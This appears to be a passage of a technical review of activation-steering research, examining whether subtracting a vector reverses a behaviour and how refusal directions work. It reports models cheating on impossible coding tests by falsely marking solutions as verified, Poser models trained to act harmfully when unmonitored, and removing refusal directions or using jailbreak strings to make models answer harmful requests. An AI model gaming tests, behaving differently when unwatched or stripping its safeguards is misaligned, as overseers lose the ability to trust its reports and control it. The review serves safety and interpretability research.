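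Incoherent output can also be mistaken for good behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines whether steering can make models broadly harmful. With Qwen3.5-27B and 313 test prompts, all the answers were coherent at strength 1, and only one counted as misaligned. Only 63 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only four at strength 5. A low count of misaligned answers at strength 1 therefore means that the steering did little, while a low count at strength 5 could mean that the model had stopped making sense.

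Disrupted output can be mistaken for a reversal. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes disturbing single neurons while a model sorted lists from smallest to largest. In one condition, 62% of the outputs were disrupted, and most of the lists that were no longer ascending were scrambled, not descending. A test that only checked whether the list was ascending would have counted them all as reversals. Likewise, a model that gives fewer true answers has not necessarily begun to lie. The scoring needs a category for answers that show neither the behaviour nor its opposite.

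So a good test uses several strengths on each side of zero, and checks that the score moves steadily in one direction as the strength goes from negative to positive. The usual measure of this is the *Spearman correlation*, which ranks the strengths, ranks the scores, and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if every increase in strength raises the score and −1 if every increase lowers it. These invented scores show what it can and cannot pick up:

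| Pattern | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 1 |
| Both signs raise the score | 68 | 63 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 0.3 |
| Mostly one-sided | 58 | 59 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 1 |

The measure detects the U-shape but misses the one-sided effect, because it uses only the order of the scores, not their size. It also needs scores at enough strengths to make a steady rise by chance unlikely. Three scores in random order will rise steadily one time in six, and five will do so one time in 120.

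Torop and colleagues tested more than 40 steering strengths and classed a vector as regular or inverted only if the Spearman correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. They excluded strengths that damaged the model. On multiple-choice questions, these were strengths that produced more invalid answers than the baseline or made the model pick the same option more than 80% of the time. In free text, they were strengths that produced more than 5% broken answers. Any remaining broken answers got the worst possible score for the steering's intended effect, so that damage would not count as success.

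Others limit the damage differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* describes choosing the largest strength at which the behaviour is still rising steadily. Raj limits the loss of accuracy on three general tests to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and rejects any strength that might exceed the limit. Such filters may reject a strength of +2 but keep −2, and the two parts are only meaningful when both effects are measured at the same magnitude.

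Researchers can't give training data a negative strength, but they can vary the share of it that they flip, much as Wei and colleagues did with the labels in a prompt. If the effect depends on content, the behaviour should change steadily as the flipped share grows.

### Five possible outcomes

The table assumes that the original should increase the behaviour. The numbers are invented, and real results will rarely be this neat.

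| Outcome | *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ | Sign-dependent and sign-independent parts | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric reversal | +10, −10 | 10, 0 | The stated content works as described, or something else that reverses along with it, such as the length of the answers, does the work. |
| One-sided effect | +10, 0 | 5, 5 | The behaviour is near a floor or ceiling; the flipped version is weaker or less believable; a shared effect cancels the flipped content; or the influence only works one way. |
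| Same-direction effect | +10, +8 | 1, 9 | The topic, the format or the extra training matters more than the message; both versions damage the model; or the flip left the active part of the content in place. |
| Opposite to prediction | −10, +10 | −10, 0 | The researcher has the sign wrong; the vector detects the concept but pushes against it; or the model treats the text as an example of what to avoid. |
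| No effect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | The intervention is too weak; the measure is too coarse; the model does not use the content; or effects on different inputs cancel. |

A vector with no meaningful content can still shift behavior in the same direction under both signs. Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors lowered Qwen's sycophancy by an average of 0.76 log-odds under one sign and 1.10 under the other, although individual vectors varied widely. The sign-dependent part of this effect is 0.17 and the sign-independent part is −0.93. Subtracting the vector they had built for sycophancy lowered sycophancy by 1.97, so a random vector of the same size had, on average, more than half the effect.

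## Does the negative of a steering vector produce the opposite behaviour?

Subtracting a steering vector moves a model's activations exactly as far as adding it, but in the opposite direction. The resulting text isn't necessarily opposite, because many later layers process the changed activations before the model picks a word. Some vectors do work in both directions. For example, a corrigibility vector might make a model more corrigible when researchers add it and less corrigible when they subtract it. Other vectors work in only one direction, and some have the opposite effect from their label.

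### Adding and subtracting in Llama 2

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, a method many later studies follow. Other papers often cite the paper under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky. CAA applies the averaging recipe from the first section to questions with two possible answers, A and B. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the letter at the end, and the activations come from that letter. To steer the model, the team added or subtracted the vector at every position after the question.

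They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, for the version of Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters. The last two columns apply the split from the previous section, in percentage points. ("Myopic reward" means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.)

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Baseline | Vector added | Sign-dependent part | Sign-independent part |
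|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 45% | 57% | 83% | 19 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 42% | 54% | 78% | 18 | 6 |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Refusal | 56% | 78% | 86% | 15 | −7 |
| Myopic reward | 44% | 49% | 66% | 11 | 6 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 20% | 22% | 39% | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% | 2 | −5 |

Six of the seven behaviours moved in opposite directions under the two signs of the vector, but by unequal amounts. The effect on coordination with other AIs was nearly one-sided, with a rise of 17 points under one sign and a fall of 2 under the other. These shifts are still lopsided in log-odds (about +0.8 and −0.1, computed from the averages), so a floor effect doesn't explain the asymmetry. Sycophancy fell under both signs, but drops of 3 and 7 points are small for a test with 50 questions.

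The asymmetry in this experiment depends partly on where the model starts. Panickssery and colleagues repeated the experiment with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to show the behaviour. For survival instinct, this raised the baseline probability of the behaviour from 35% to 52%. Adding the vector then raised the probability by 26 points and subtracting it lowered the probability by 23, a nearly symmetric effect. With a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour, the baseline was 26% and subtracting the vector did almost nothing. Subtraction left the probability at 28% or 29% with either prompt or with none, so it seems to have removed whatever survival instinct the prompt had brought out and had little effect when there was none to remove.

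This fits a criticism in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) that CAA adds a fixed amount to the activations regardless of how much of the behaviour the model already shows. So a vector may have the right label even when subtracting it does nothing. A simple way to check is to subtract it on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues report that, in free text, adding a vector raised GPT-4's rating of how strongly the text showed the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the rating, for all seven behaviours. They kept the steering strengths modest because stronger steering made the writing worse. In their best-known example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added, the model calls this a great idea, and with the vector subtracted, it warns about sugar and fat. This is weak evidence that subtracting the vector changed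 the answer, because the example doesn't include the unsteered answer and an ordinary chatbot would probably give the warning anyway.

### Questions that move the wrong way

A vector can reverse a behaviour on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. Tan and colleagues applied CAA to 40 sets of two-option questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and computed the slope for each question. They call a question "anti-steerable" if adding the vector makes the model less likely to give the target answer. Torop and colleagues put the share of such questions at 3% to 50%, depending on the setting.

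The answer format causes part of the trouble. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B, and whether "Yes" or "No", matched the target behaviour, so that a vector could not simply represent "A" or "Yes". The vectors still moved the model more easily towards some formats than others. One corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and across behaviours steering generally worked better towards "Yes". Correcting for the model's baseline tendency to choose a particular letter doesn't remove this bias, because the bias affects how far steering moves the answer, not where the answer starts.

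A steering vector can pass a sign-flip test even when much of its effect is unrelated to its content. As an invented example, suppose adding a vector raises the log-odds of the power-seeking answer by 1 because of its content, and raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 1.5 for an unrelated reason. When "Yes" is the power-seeking answer, the total effect is +2.5. When "No" is, the effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, half of them move the wrong way, yet the average effect is +1. Subtracting the vector gives −2.5 and +0.5, with an average of −1. The average and the effect on each question reverse exactly, even though the larger of the two effects has nothing to do with power. Scoring the questions where "Yes" is the power-seeking answer separately from those where "No" is would reveal the problem.

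Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the models' average slopes. Much of the difficulty therefore probably comes from the behaviours, or from how the questions present them. Vectors usually kept working when Tan and colleagues changed the prompt, but they transferred less well when the change also altered how the unsteered model behaved. This is a problem for anyone who wants a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

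In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for features of the training examples that predict reliable steering, using 36 sets of questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. He found that steering was more reliable when the differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. The first result makes sense, because an average of differences that point in many directions may not represent any of them. Torop and colleagues cite an earlier paper, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues' *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), for the finding that anti-steerable questions mainly occur with vectors that separate the examples poorly.

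Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. So a vector can steer successfully without being the model's unique representation of the behaviour, and subtracting any of several different vectors may reduce it. He suspects that steering is unreliable because a single fixed shift is too simple to capture how models represent many behaviours.

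Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, appear to contradict Braun. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. But they measured separation by the size of the gap between the two groups, which can be large even when the groups overlap heavily. They also scored how much of the behaviour the steered model showed, whereas Braun was interested in how consistently steering changed it, so the two results could both be right. Bas and Novak report only positive strengths, so their results don't show whether subtraction works.

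### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

A vector *v* that separates the examples almost perfectly can still have the wrong sign. Positive examples score higher along *v* on average, because the gap between the two averages is |*v*|², which can't be negative. This makes *v* a detector, but its effect on behaviour depends on the slope *s* from earlier sections, and the method for computing *v* doesn't guarantee that *s* is positive.

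Increasing a signal that detects something can reduce the thing it detects. For example, a high thermostat reading is good evidence that a room is warm, but if someone tampers with the sensor so that it reads five degrees too high, the heating switches off and the room gets colder. Some parts of a language model might work similarly, though nobody has shown that this explains the vectors' behaviour in the next experiment.

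Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors in *attention heads*, the components of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They tested five concepts (truthfulness, refusal, corrigibility, myopia and wealth-seeking) in Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For each head they computed a vector in the usual way and measured how well it detected the concept, using the AUC. This is the chance that a random example of the concept scores higher along the vector than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They kept heads with an AUC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) and steered each one alone, at strengths from −200 to 200.

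For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked the three regular vectors and the three *inverted* vectors with the largest effects. An inverted vector suppresses the concept when added and promotes it when subtracted. They then tested the 45 vectors of each kind on new questions. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen was an excellent detector, with an AUC of 0.97, but every increase in steering strength made the model less inclined to seek wealth (a Spearman correlation of −1). The total effect was large, at 0.5 on the multiple-choice score.

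The average effect of these vectors is consistently in the wrong direction, whereas Tan and colleagues' anti-steerable questions were inputs on which a vector failed even though it worked on average. Torop and colleagues deliberately picked extreme cases, so their experiment shows that inverted vectors exist in all 15 combinations, but not how common they are.

Torop and colleagues found a way to recognise inverted vectors without generating any text. They steered one head and watched the later heads that were also good at detecting the concept. Each later head has its own vector, so they could measure how far its output moved towards or away from the concept, relative to how much that output normally varies between questions. They fitted a slope to these changes across steering strengths and averaged the slopes over the later heads. The result tended to be positive for regular vectors, meaning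 that adding the concept in one head moved the later heads' outputs towards it, and negative for inverted vectors. This score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% of the vectors correctly. Torop and colleagues treat the pattern as a diagnostic sign, not as an explanation of why some vectors are inverted.

Inverted vectors can weaken inference-time intervention, a method that steers the heads that best detect a concept and gives them all the same sign. Any inverted heads among them work against the rest. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign of every head with a negative score. They tested this in 30 experiments, which tried to promote and to suppress each of five concepts in three models. Flipping the signs improved 27 of them, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three that did not improve were all in Qwen.

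The unmodified method failed on truthfulness in Gemma. The unsteered model scored 0.71. Steering to promote truthfulness left the score at 0.71, and steering to suppress it raised the score to 0.75. After the selective flips, promotion gave 0.82 and suppression gave 0.65. The team chose the strength separately for each direction, so these results don't allow an exact split into sign-dependent and sign-independent parts. The original failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that models have no usable direction for truthfulness, when in fact several heads had the wrong sign.

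An inverted vector passes any test that checks only whether adding and subtracting it have opposite effects. It fails only if the researcher has predicted which sign should increase the behaviour. Without that prediction, someone could run both signs, keep the one that worked and call the vector "wealth-seeking" either way. Some methods, such as those based on principal components, already need a rule for choosing the sign. One common rule is to point the vector towards the positive examples, which would give the wrong sign for every inverted vector.

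Stating the sign in advance also lets a researcher combine several modest results into stronger evidence. Someone guessing the sign for ten unrelated behaviours would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 tries. Learning the sign from one set of questions and using it on another, as Torop and colleagues did, is fine if the aim is to control the model. But a researcher who does this can no longer claim that the vector's content predicts its effect.

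### One vector, two scenarios

The correct sign can also depend on the situation. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post about the small open model Gemma 2 2B, gives the model a stressful coding task in which it has failed an impossible test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. The model can answer honestly or cheat, for instance by setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified. Nobody had trained it to cheat. The author steered the model with a vector for being calm and confident, computed from pairs of stories, and had another language model judge 50 answers per condition.

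Without steering, the model cheated in 26% of cases. Adding the vector raised this to 44%, and subtracting it lowered it to 4%. The sign-dependent part is 20 points and the sign-independent part is −2 points, so the reversal is nearly symmetric. The result is slightly alarming because a developer would probably want a calm and confident assistant.

In a second scenario, the model could cheat by copying an answer from a stored file. The baseline cheating rate was 46%. Adding the same vector at the same strength lowered it to 8%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%. The sign-dependent part is therefore 4 points and the sign-independent part is −42 points. A researcher who had tried only the first scenario would have concluded that calm confidence causes cheating, whereas the second scenario alone might have suggested that almost any push along this direction prevents it.

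The post also tests a vector computed from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation. In one scenario, the vector worked in both directions. Cheating was 65% in the baseline, 72% with the vector added and 20% with it subtracted. But the post mostly reports the "full swing" between the two signs, which leaves out the baseline. It counts a second version of the vector as a success because the swing was 32 points, but both signs reduced cheating, from 76% in the baseline to 66% with the vector added and 34% with it subtracted.

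The author then tried to reduce cheating with *probes*, directions trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer cheats. The probes could tell cheating answers from honest ones, but subtracting two of them didn't consistently reduce cheating. Averaged over three conditions, subtracting the main one changed cheating by 0 points according to one AI judge and lowered it by 9 according to another, mostly because of a single condition. This isn't a full sign-flip test because the post doesn't report adding the probe directions. It does report both removing and injecting a single component of the activations associated with cheating. Each raised cheating by about 25 points, which suggests that either change disrupted the model's deliberation.

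These results come from one person's work on one small model, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited with AI. The two AI judges agreed only moderately on what counts as cheating, and the author trusts only gaps larger than about 15 points. In the probe experiment, the rate of cheating without steering or suppression was 80% according to one judge and 33% according to the other, in the scenario where the baseline had been 26%. The drop from 46% to 8% is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are less reliable.

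A similar failure appeared in models built to misbehave. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes Poser, a set of models, some of which were trained to choose harmful actions when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them and harmless actions otherwise. Poser's creators used CAA to look for a vector that controlled this choice, using only prompts on which the models behaved well. Both adding and subtracting the vector made the models choose the harmful action. A developer who had tested only addition might have concluded that subtraction would make the models safe.

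The post reports better results from training a vector on a single prompt rather than averaging differences. The researchers adjusted the vector step by step until adding it changed the model's answer to that prompt. On new prompts where the model had behaved well, adding the best vector switched 93.4% of its choices to the harmful action. On prompts where it had behaved badly, subtracting the vector switched 83.4% to the harmless one. Testing each sign where the behaviour had room to change avoids floor and ceiling effects. Both figures are for the best of several vectors, so they somewhat overstate how well the method usually works, although the typical vector of the largest size also did well. The subtraction result is more impressive because the vector was trained only by adding it.

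### Vectors trained to reverse

Other methods train a vector with both signs, so a reversal proves much less. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised CAA for deriving its vectors from answers that researchers supply, which the model may not go along with. In one example, they attached the answer "(A)", which meant secretly keeping a fortune in gold, but the model's continuation recommended honesty even with the wealth-seeking vector added. The activations at the letter "A" may therefore be weak evidence of what a wealth-seeking answer from the model would involve.

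Their alternative, *bi-directional preference optimization* (BiPO), trains the vector on pairs of complete answers. One answer shows the target behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Let Δ(*v*) be the amount by which adding *v* raises the log-probability of the target answer, minus the amount by which it raises that of the opposite answer. At each training step, the method picks *d* = +1 or *d* = −1 at random and adjusts *v* to reduce

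−log σ(*d* · β · Δ(*d*·*v*))

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, set to 0.1. When *d* is +1, this pushes Δ(*v*) up, so adding the vector favours the target answer. When *d* is −1, it pushes Δ(−*v*) down, so subtracting the vector favours the opposite answer. The loss is DPO's, with the preference labels swapped whenever the vector is subtracted.

Subtracting Cao and colleagues' steering vectors had the opposite effect to adding them. GPT-4 scored Llama 2 7B Chat's answers from 1 to 4 for power-seeking, and the average was 1.20 with the vector subtracted, 1.67 at baseline and 2.38 with it added. For wealth-seeking, the scores were 1.25, 1.46 and 1.89. Subtracting changed the scores less than adding did, but the scale leaves little room below the baseline. Cao and colleagues also trained a vector for complying with harmful requests. Adding it raised compliance with plain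 harmful questions from 0% to 73%. Subtracting it lowered compliance from 16% to 0% on questions with an added string of characters designed to defeat the model's safeguards. CAA vectors had no effect in either compliance test.

These vectors worked better than the ones they replaced in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but their reversals are weak evidence that −*v* naturally means the opposite of *v*, because they were trained to reverse. With 4,096 numbers to adjust in Llama 2 7B, the same method could presumably produce a vector that makes a model formal when added and keen to discuss cheese when subtracted, even though those behaviours aren't opposites. The tests used new questions, so they do show that the training generalised. To learn whether the model itself represents two behaviours as opposites, a researcher could train with only one sign and then test the other, as the Poser experiment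 did.

People who want to turn a behaviour both up and down have no reason to train a steering vector in only one direction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for example, used BiPO to train 32 vectors that make Llama 3.1 models seek or avoid a relationship with the user.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO is held back by its other goal of keeping the steered model close to the original. Their method, *reference-free preference steering* (RePS), drops that goal and treats the two directions differently. On the positive side, training adds the vector and favours an answer that contains the concept. On the negative side it doesn't subtract a fixed amount. Where the activations *h* already point along the vector *w*, it deletes that component:

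*h* − max(0, *h*·*w*) / |*w*|² · *w*

Where the activations don't contain the concept, the intervention changes nothing. The training objective then favours the ordinary answer without the concept. RePS therefore trains its vectors to remove a concept, which the first section distinguishes from negating it, and never directly trains −*w* to produce the opposite behaviour.

When Wu and colleagues tested suppression, though, they subtracted the RePS vectors and compared them with simpler vectors, trained only to make text containing the concept more likely. The score, from 0 to 2, combined absence of the concept, fluency and following the user's instruction. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the simpler vectors scored 1.211 at one layer and the RePS vectors 1.205. In Gemma 3 12B, the simpler vectors scored 0.912 and the RePS vectors 1.035. Training for suppression therefore helped somewhat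 in the larger models, but vectors trained without it did nearly as well.

That is fairly good evidence that subtracting a vector can suppress a concept even if nobody trained the vector to do so. But suppressing a concept is different from producing its opposite. One concept in this kind of test, "terms related to apple trees", has no opposite, so subtraction can only remove those terms. The difference matters a great deal for honesty, because suppressing it might make a model careless about facts without making it deceptive.

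## Adding and removing the refusal direction

Steering works unusually well on refusal. By changing activations along one direction, researchers can make a chat model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. The difference between suppressing a behaviour and producing its opposite matters less for refusal than for honesty, because a model that doesn't refuse a request will usually try to answer it. Being able to steer refusal both ways doesn't establish that a model's safety depends on a single direction, and several studies from 2026 suggest that this is only partly true.

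### What the two tests can establish

The result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

*r* = (average *h* over harmful requests) − (average *h* over harmless requests)

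This is the averaging method from the first section, except that the requests aren't paired and the activations are recorded before the model starts its answer.

Adding *r* on harmless requests tests whether the direction is *sufficient* for refusal. If the model then declines to draft a meal plan, adding *r* was enough to make it refuse. Removing *r* on harmful requests tests whether the direction is *necessary*. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on something that lay along *r*. Arditi and colleagues used 100 requests for each test and concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient.

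"Sufficient" and "necessary" are weaker claims here than in logic. Adding the direction is sufficient for refusal in a model whose other parts work normally, and the direction is necessary for refusing the kinds of request in the test. Without it, the model might still refuse other kinds. Two-way control was also one of the criteria Arditi and colleagues used to choose *r* from many candidates, which they tested on separate requests. Its success on new requests shows that the control generalises, but they would probably not have chosen a direction that worked only one way.

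The two tests need different requests because of floor and ceiling effects. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tried adding and subtracting the direction on both harmful and harmless requests. Before steering, their main model, Qwen3-4B, refused every harmful request and very few harmless ones, so only two of the four combinations could change the refusal rate much: adding the direction on harmless requests and subtracting it on harmful ones.

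*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that adding a refusal vector made three small models refuse 97% to 100% of harmless requests, while subtracting it made them answer 80% to 85% of harmful ones. This difference doesn't show that refusal is easier to cause than to remove, because the amount of steering needed to change a model's answer to a typical harmless request has no fixed relation to the amount needed for a harmful one. The rates also can't be used to separate the part of the effect that depends on the vector's sign from the part that doesn't, because that requires measuring both effects on the same requests.

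The tests also don't establish what *r* represents. It marks the difference between harmful and harmless requests, not between refusing and complying, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent something like "harm" or "danger". The labels "refusal", "harm" and "danger" all predict the same two results. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

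Researchers usually take their harmful and harmless requests from unrelated collections, which may also differ in topic and style. Itai and colleagues instead wrote pairs of requests that share a template, such as one for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. Directions computed from these pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections, both when added and when subtracted, and random vectors had no effect. The usual refusal direction therefore probably has some components unrelated to refusal.

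### Why removal is not subtraction

Let *r̂* be *r* scaled to length one, and let *c* = *h*·*r̂* measure how far the activations lie along it. The two operations are:

removal: *h* − *c*·*r̂*

subtraction: *h* − *a*·*r̂*

Removal always leaves the component at zero, while subtraction leaves it at *c* − *a*, which can be past zero. These invented numbers show the difference for *a* = 6:

| Request | Component before | After removal | After subtraction |
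|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Borderline | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Harmless | −2 | 0 | −8 |

Subtraction leaves some of the component in the first case and overshoots in the second. In the third, removal raises the component, while subtraction lowers it.

Removal also works the same with −*r̂* as with *r̂*, because the vector appears twice in the formula and the two minus signs cancel. The 2024 experiment added the direction in one test and removed it in the other, so it is not strictly a sign-flip test. Its results would be the same whether subtracting *r* made a model readily help with anything or broke it. Cheng and colleagues ran the strict version by adding and subtracting the same vector.

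Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer. Removing it at only one layer would have been a weaker test of whether refusal requires the direction, because later layers can restore it.

### How many directions does refusal need?

A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that matters. Suppose a model multiplies two internal scores and refuses when the product is above 10. Harmful requests score 6 on each, for a product of 36, and harmless requests score 1 on each. Adding 12 to the first score of a harmless request raises the product to 13, so the model refuses. Setting the first score of a harmful request to zero makes the product zero, so the model answers. The first score looks both sufficient and necessary for refusal, but the same tests would give the same results for the second score, since refusal depends on both.

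Real models may work a little like this. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call cones, that can all control refusal.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried to count the directions needed to control refusal. They added or removed one, two, three or five at a time. If refusal needs *t* directions, control should improve up to *t* and then level off. They counted only coherent answers as successes.

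One direction was enough for ordinary safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and using more brought little improvement. Different directions could work, though. All three methods of extracting a direction worked in Qwen, and two of them worked in Llama.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to harm by instructing the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions computed from these refusals didn't reliably control them. In Llama, removing the directions failed in all four kinds of test. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but also made the answers less coherent. Removing the safety direction also had little effect on these refusals, so a model without it can still refuse on instruction.

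Part of this contrast may come from how the team built the directions. They built the safety directions by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but built the instructed-refusal directions by comparing finished answers. The instructed-refusal directions may therefore represent what a refusal looks like rather than what leads to one.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and some pairs were close to 0.

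The directions were tested on 200 requests in Gemma and two other models. The requests were chosen so that each model normally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, which left room for both rates to rise or fall. Adding a direction raised both refusal rates to at least 85% in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The share of correct decisions was 50% before steering and between 47.5% and 53.5% after it, so the higher refusal rates at these strengths don't indicate safer judgement.

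Removing directions gave very different results from adding them. In 27 of the 33 combinations, removing a single direction eliminated fewer than a quarter of the refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87%. A direction can trigger refusal when added even if most refusals remain when it is removed, so success at adding a direction is weak evidence that refusal depends on it. The results for the safety direction are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues report that removing it made refusals of unsafe requests collapse, but it eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals in their pooled test.

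The 11 directions carried different content, which counting refusals doesn't reveal. The direction from questions that assume the model has a body made models stress that they aren't human, and the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. To explain the common effect, Joad and colleagues broke the activations into smaller features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to one style or subject.

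Subtracting a safety direction can also affect behaviour that has little to do with safety, so measuring only responses to harmful requests can miss some of its effects. Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for harmful requests, ambiguous questions, and questions about things that don't exist. The directions were only slightly similar (0.09 to 0.19), but subtracting the one for harmful requests changed how the model handled the other two categories. In one example, when asked who plays a non-existent character in a real film, the unsteered model didn't recall any such character, but with the safety direction subtracted, it invented an actress.

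### Different vectors, shared pathways

Different directions may act alike because later parts of the model handle them the same way. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, and the rest recovered almost none.

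The paper also compared a vector made by averaging with two made by training, in two of the three models. The vectors were not very similar (0.10 to 0.42), but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found for one vector could also carry the effect of another, whereas random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of it.

Most of the steering effect passed through the information that attention heads carry. Freezing this information reduced the effect by 64% on average, while freezing which tokens the heads attend to reduced it by only 9%. One head in Gemma 2 2B worked against the rest. The researchers could interpret its contribution only after flipping its sign, when it pointed to words about harm. This resembles the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found in individual heads.

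Steering acts through these connections, but an unsteered model may decide to refuse partly by other routes, so such results don't establish that safety depends on a small and fragile part of the model. Cheng and colleagues also chose the connections by pooling runs that added the vector with runs that subtracted it, so some connections may matter mainly for one sign.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

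A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and that text can influence whether it refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) subtracted a refusal direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They varied the steering and the written reasoning separately. The table gives the share of requests the model answered.

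| Written reasoning | No steering | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| Rewritten under steering | 48% | 94% |

With the refusal direction subtracted and no written reasoning, the model answered 70% of requests. It answered far fewer with the original reasoning in place, so that text partly counteracted the steering. Rewriting the reasoning had an effect even after the steering stopped. The separate effects of 39 and 48 points add up to 87, close to the combined effect of 94 points, so the model's refusals seem to depend on both its activations and its text.

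Anyone running a sign-flip test on a reasoning model has to decide whether to keep the written reasoning fixed. In DeepSeek's model, subtracting the refusal direction appears to have a weak effect if the original reasoning is kept and a nearly complete effect if the model can rewrite it. Itai and colleagues found almost the same pattern of effects in Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning, with a correlation of 0.94 for how often it refused when it should. This is compatible with the DeepSeek results because Qwen wrote its reasoning under steering.

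Yang and colleagues tested one model and only one sign, so their experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would resist a push towards refusal just as much. Unsteered reasoning tended to include ethical objections that were missing from the steered versions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether those sentences caused the refusals.

### Refusal inside vectors for other traits

Steering vectors built for other purposes can also affect refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used CAA to make vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and counted the harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks.

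Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, which is intuitive. The vector for coordinating with other AIs made them safer, for reasons that are less obvious.

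Subtracting the vectors reversed these effects roughly symmetrically, so traits that had made a model less safe now made it safer, and vice versa. A researcher who tested only the self-awareness vector could have concluded that self-awareness makes models unsafe and cited a clean sign flip as evidence.

Li and colleagues propose instead that the vectors' effects differ because of how much each vector overlaps with the refusal direction. The vectors for self-awareness and sycophancy point partly away from that direction, and the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points partly towards it. Under one jailbreak, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. With the other jailbreak or no jailbreak, it accounted for 61% to 98%. Each figure is based on only nine vectors. Li and colleagues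 measured each vector's effect by comparing the strongest positive steering with the strongest negative steering, so the overlap explains differences only in the part of the effect that depends on sign.

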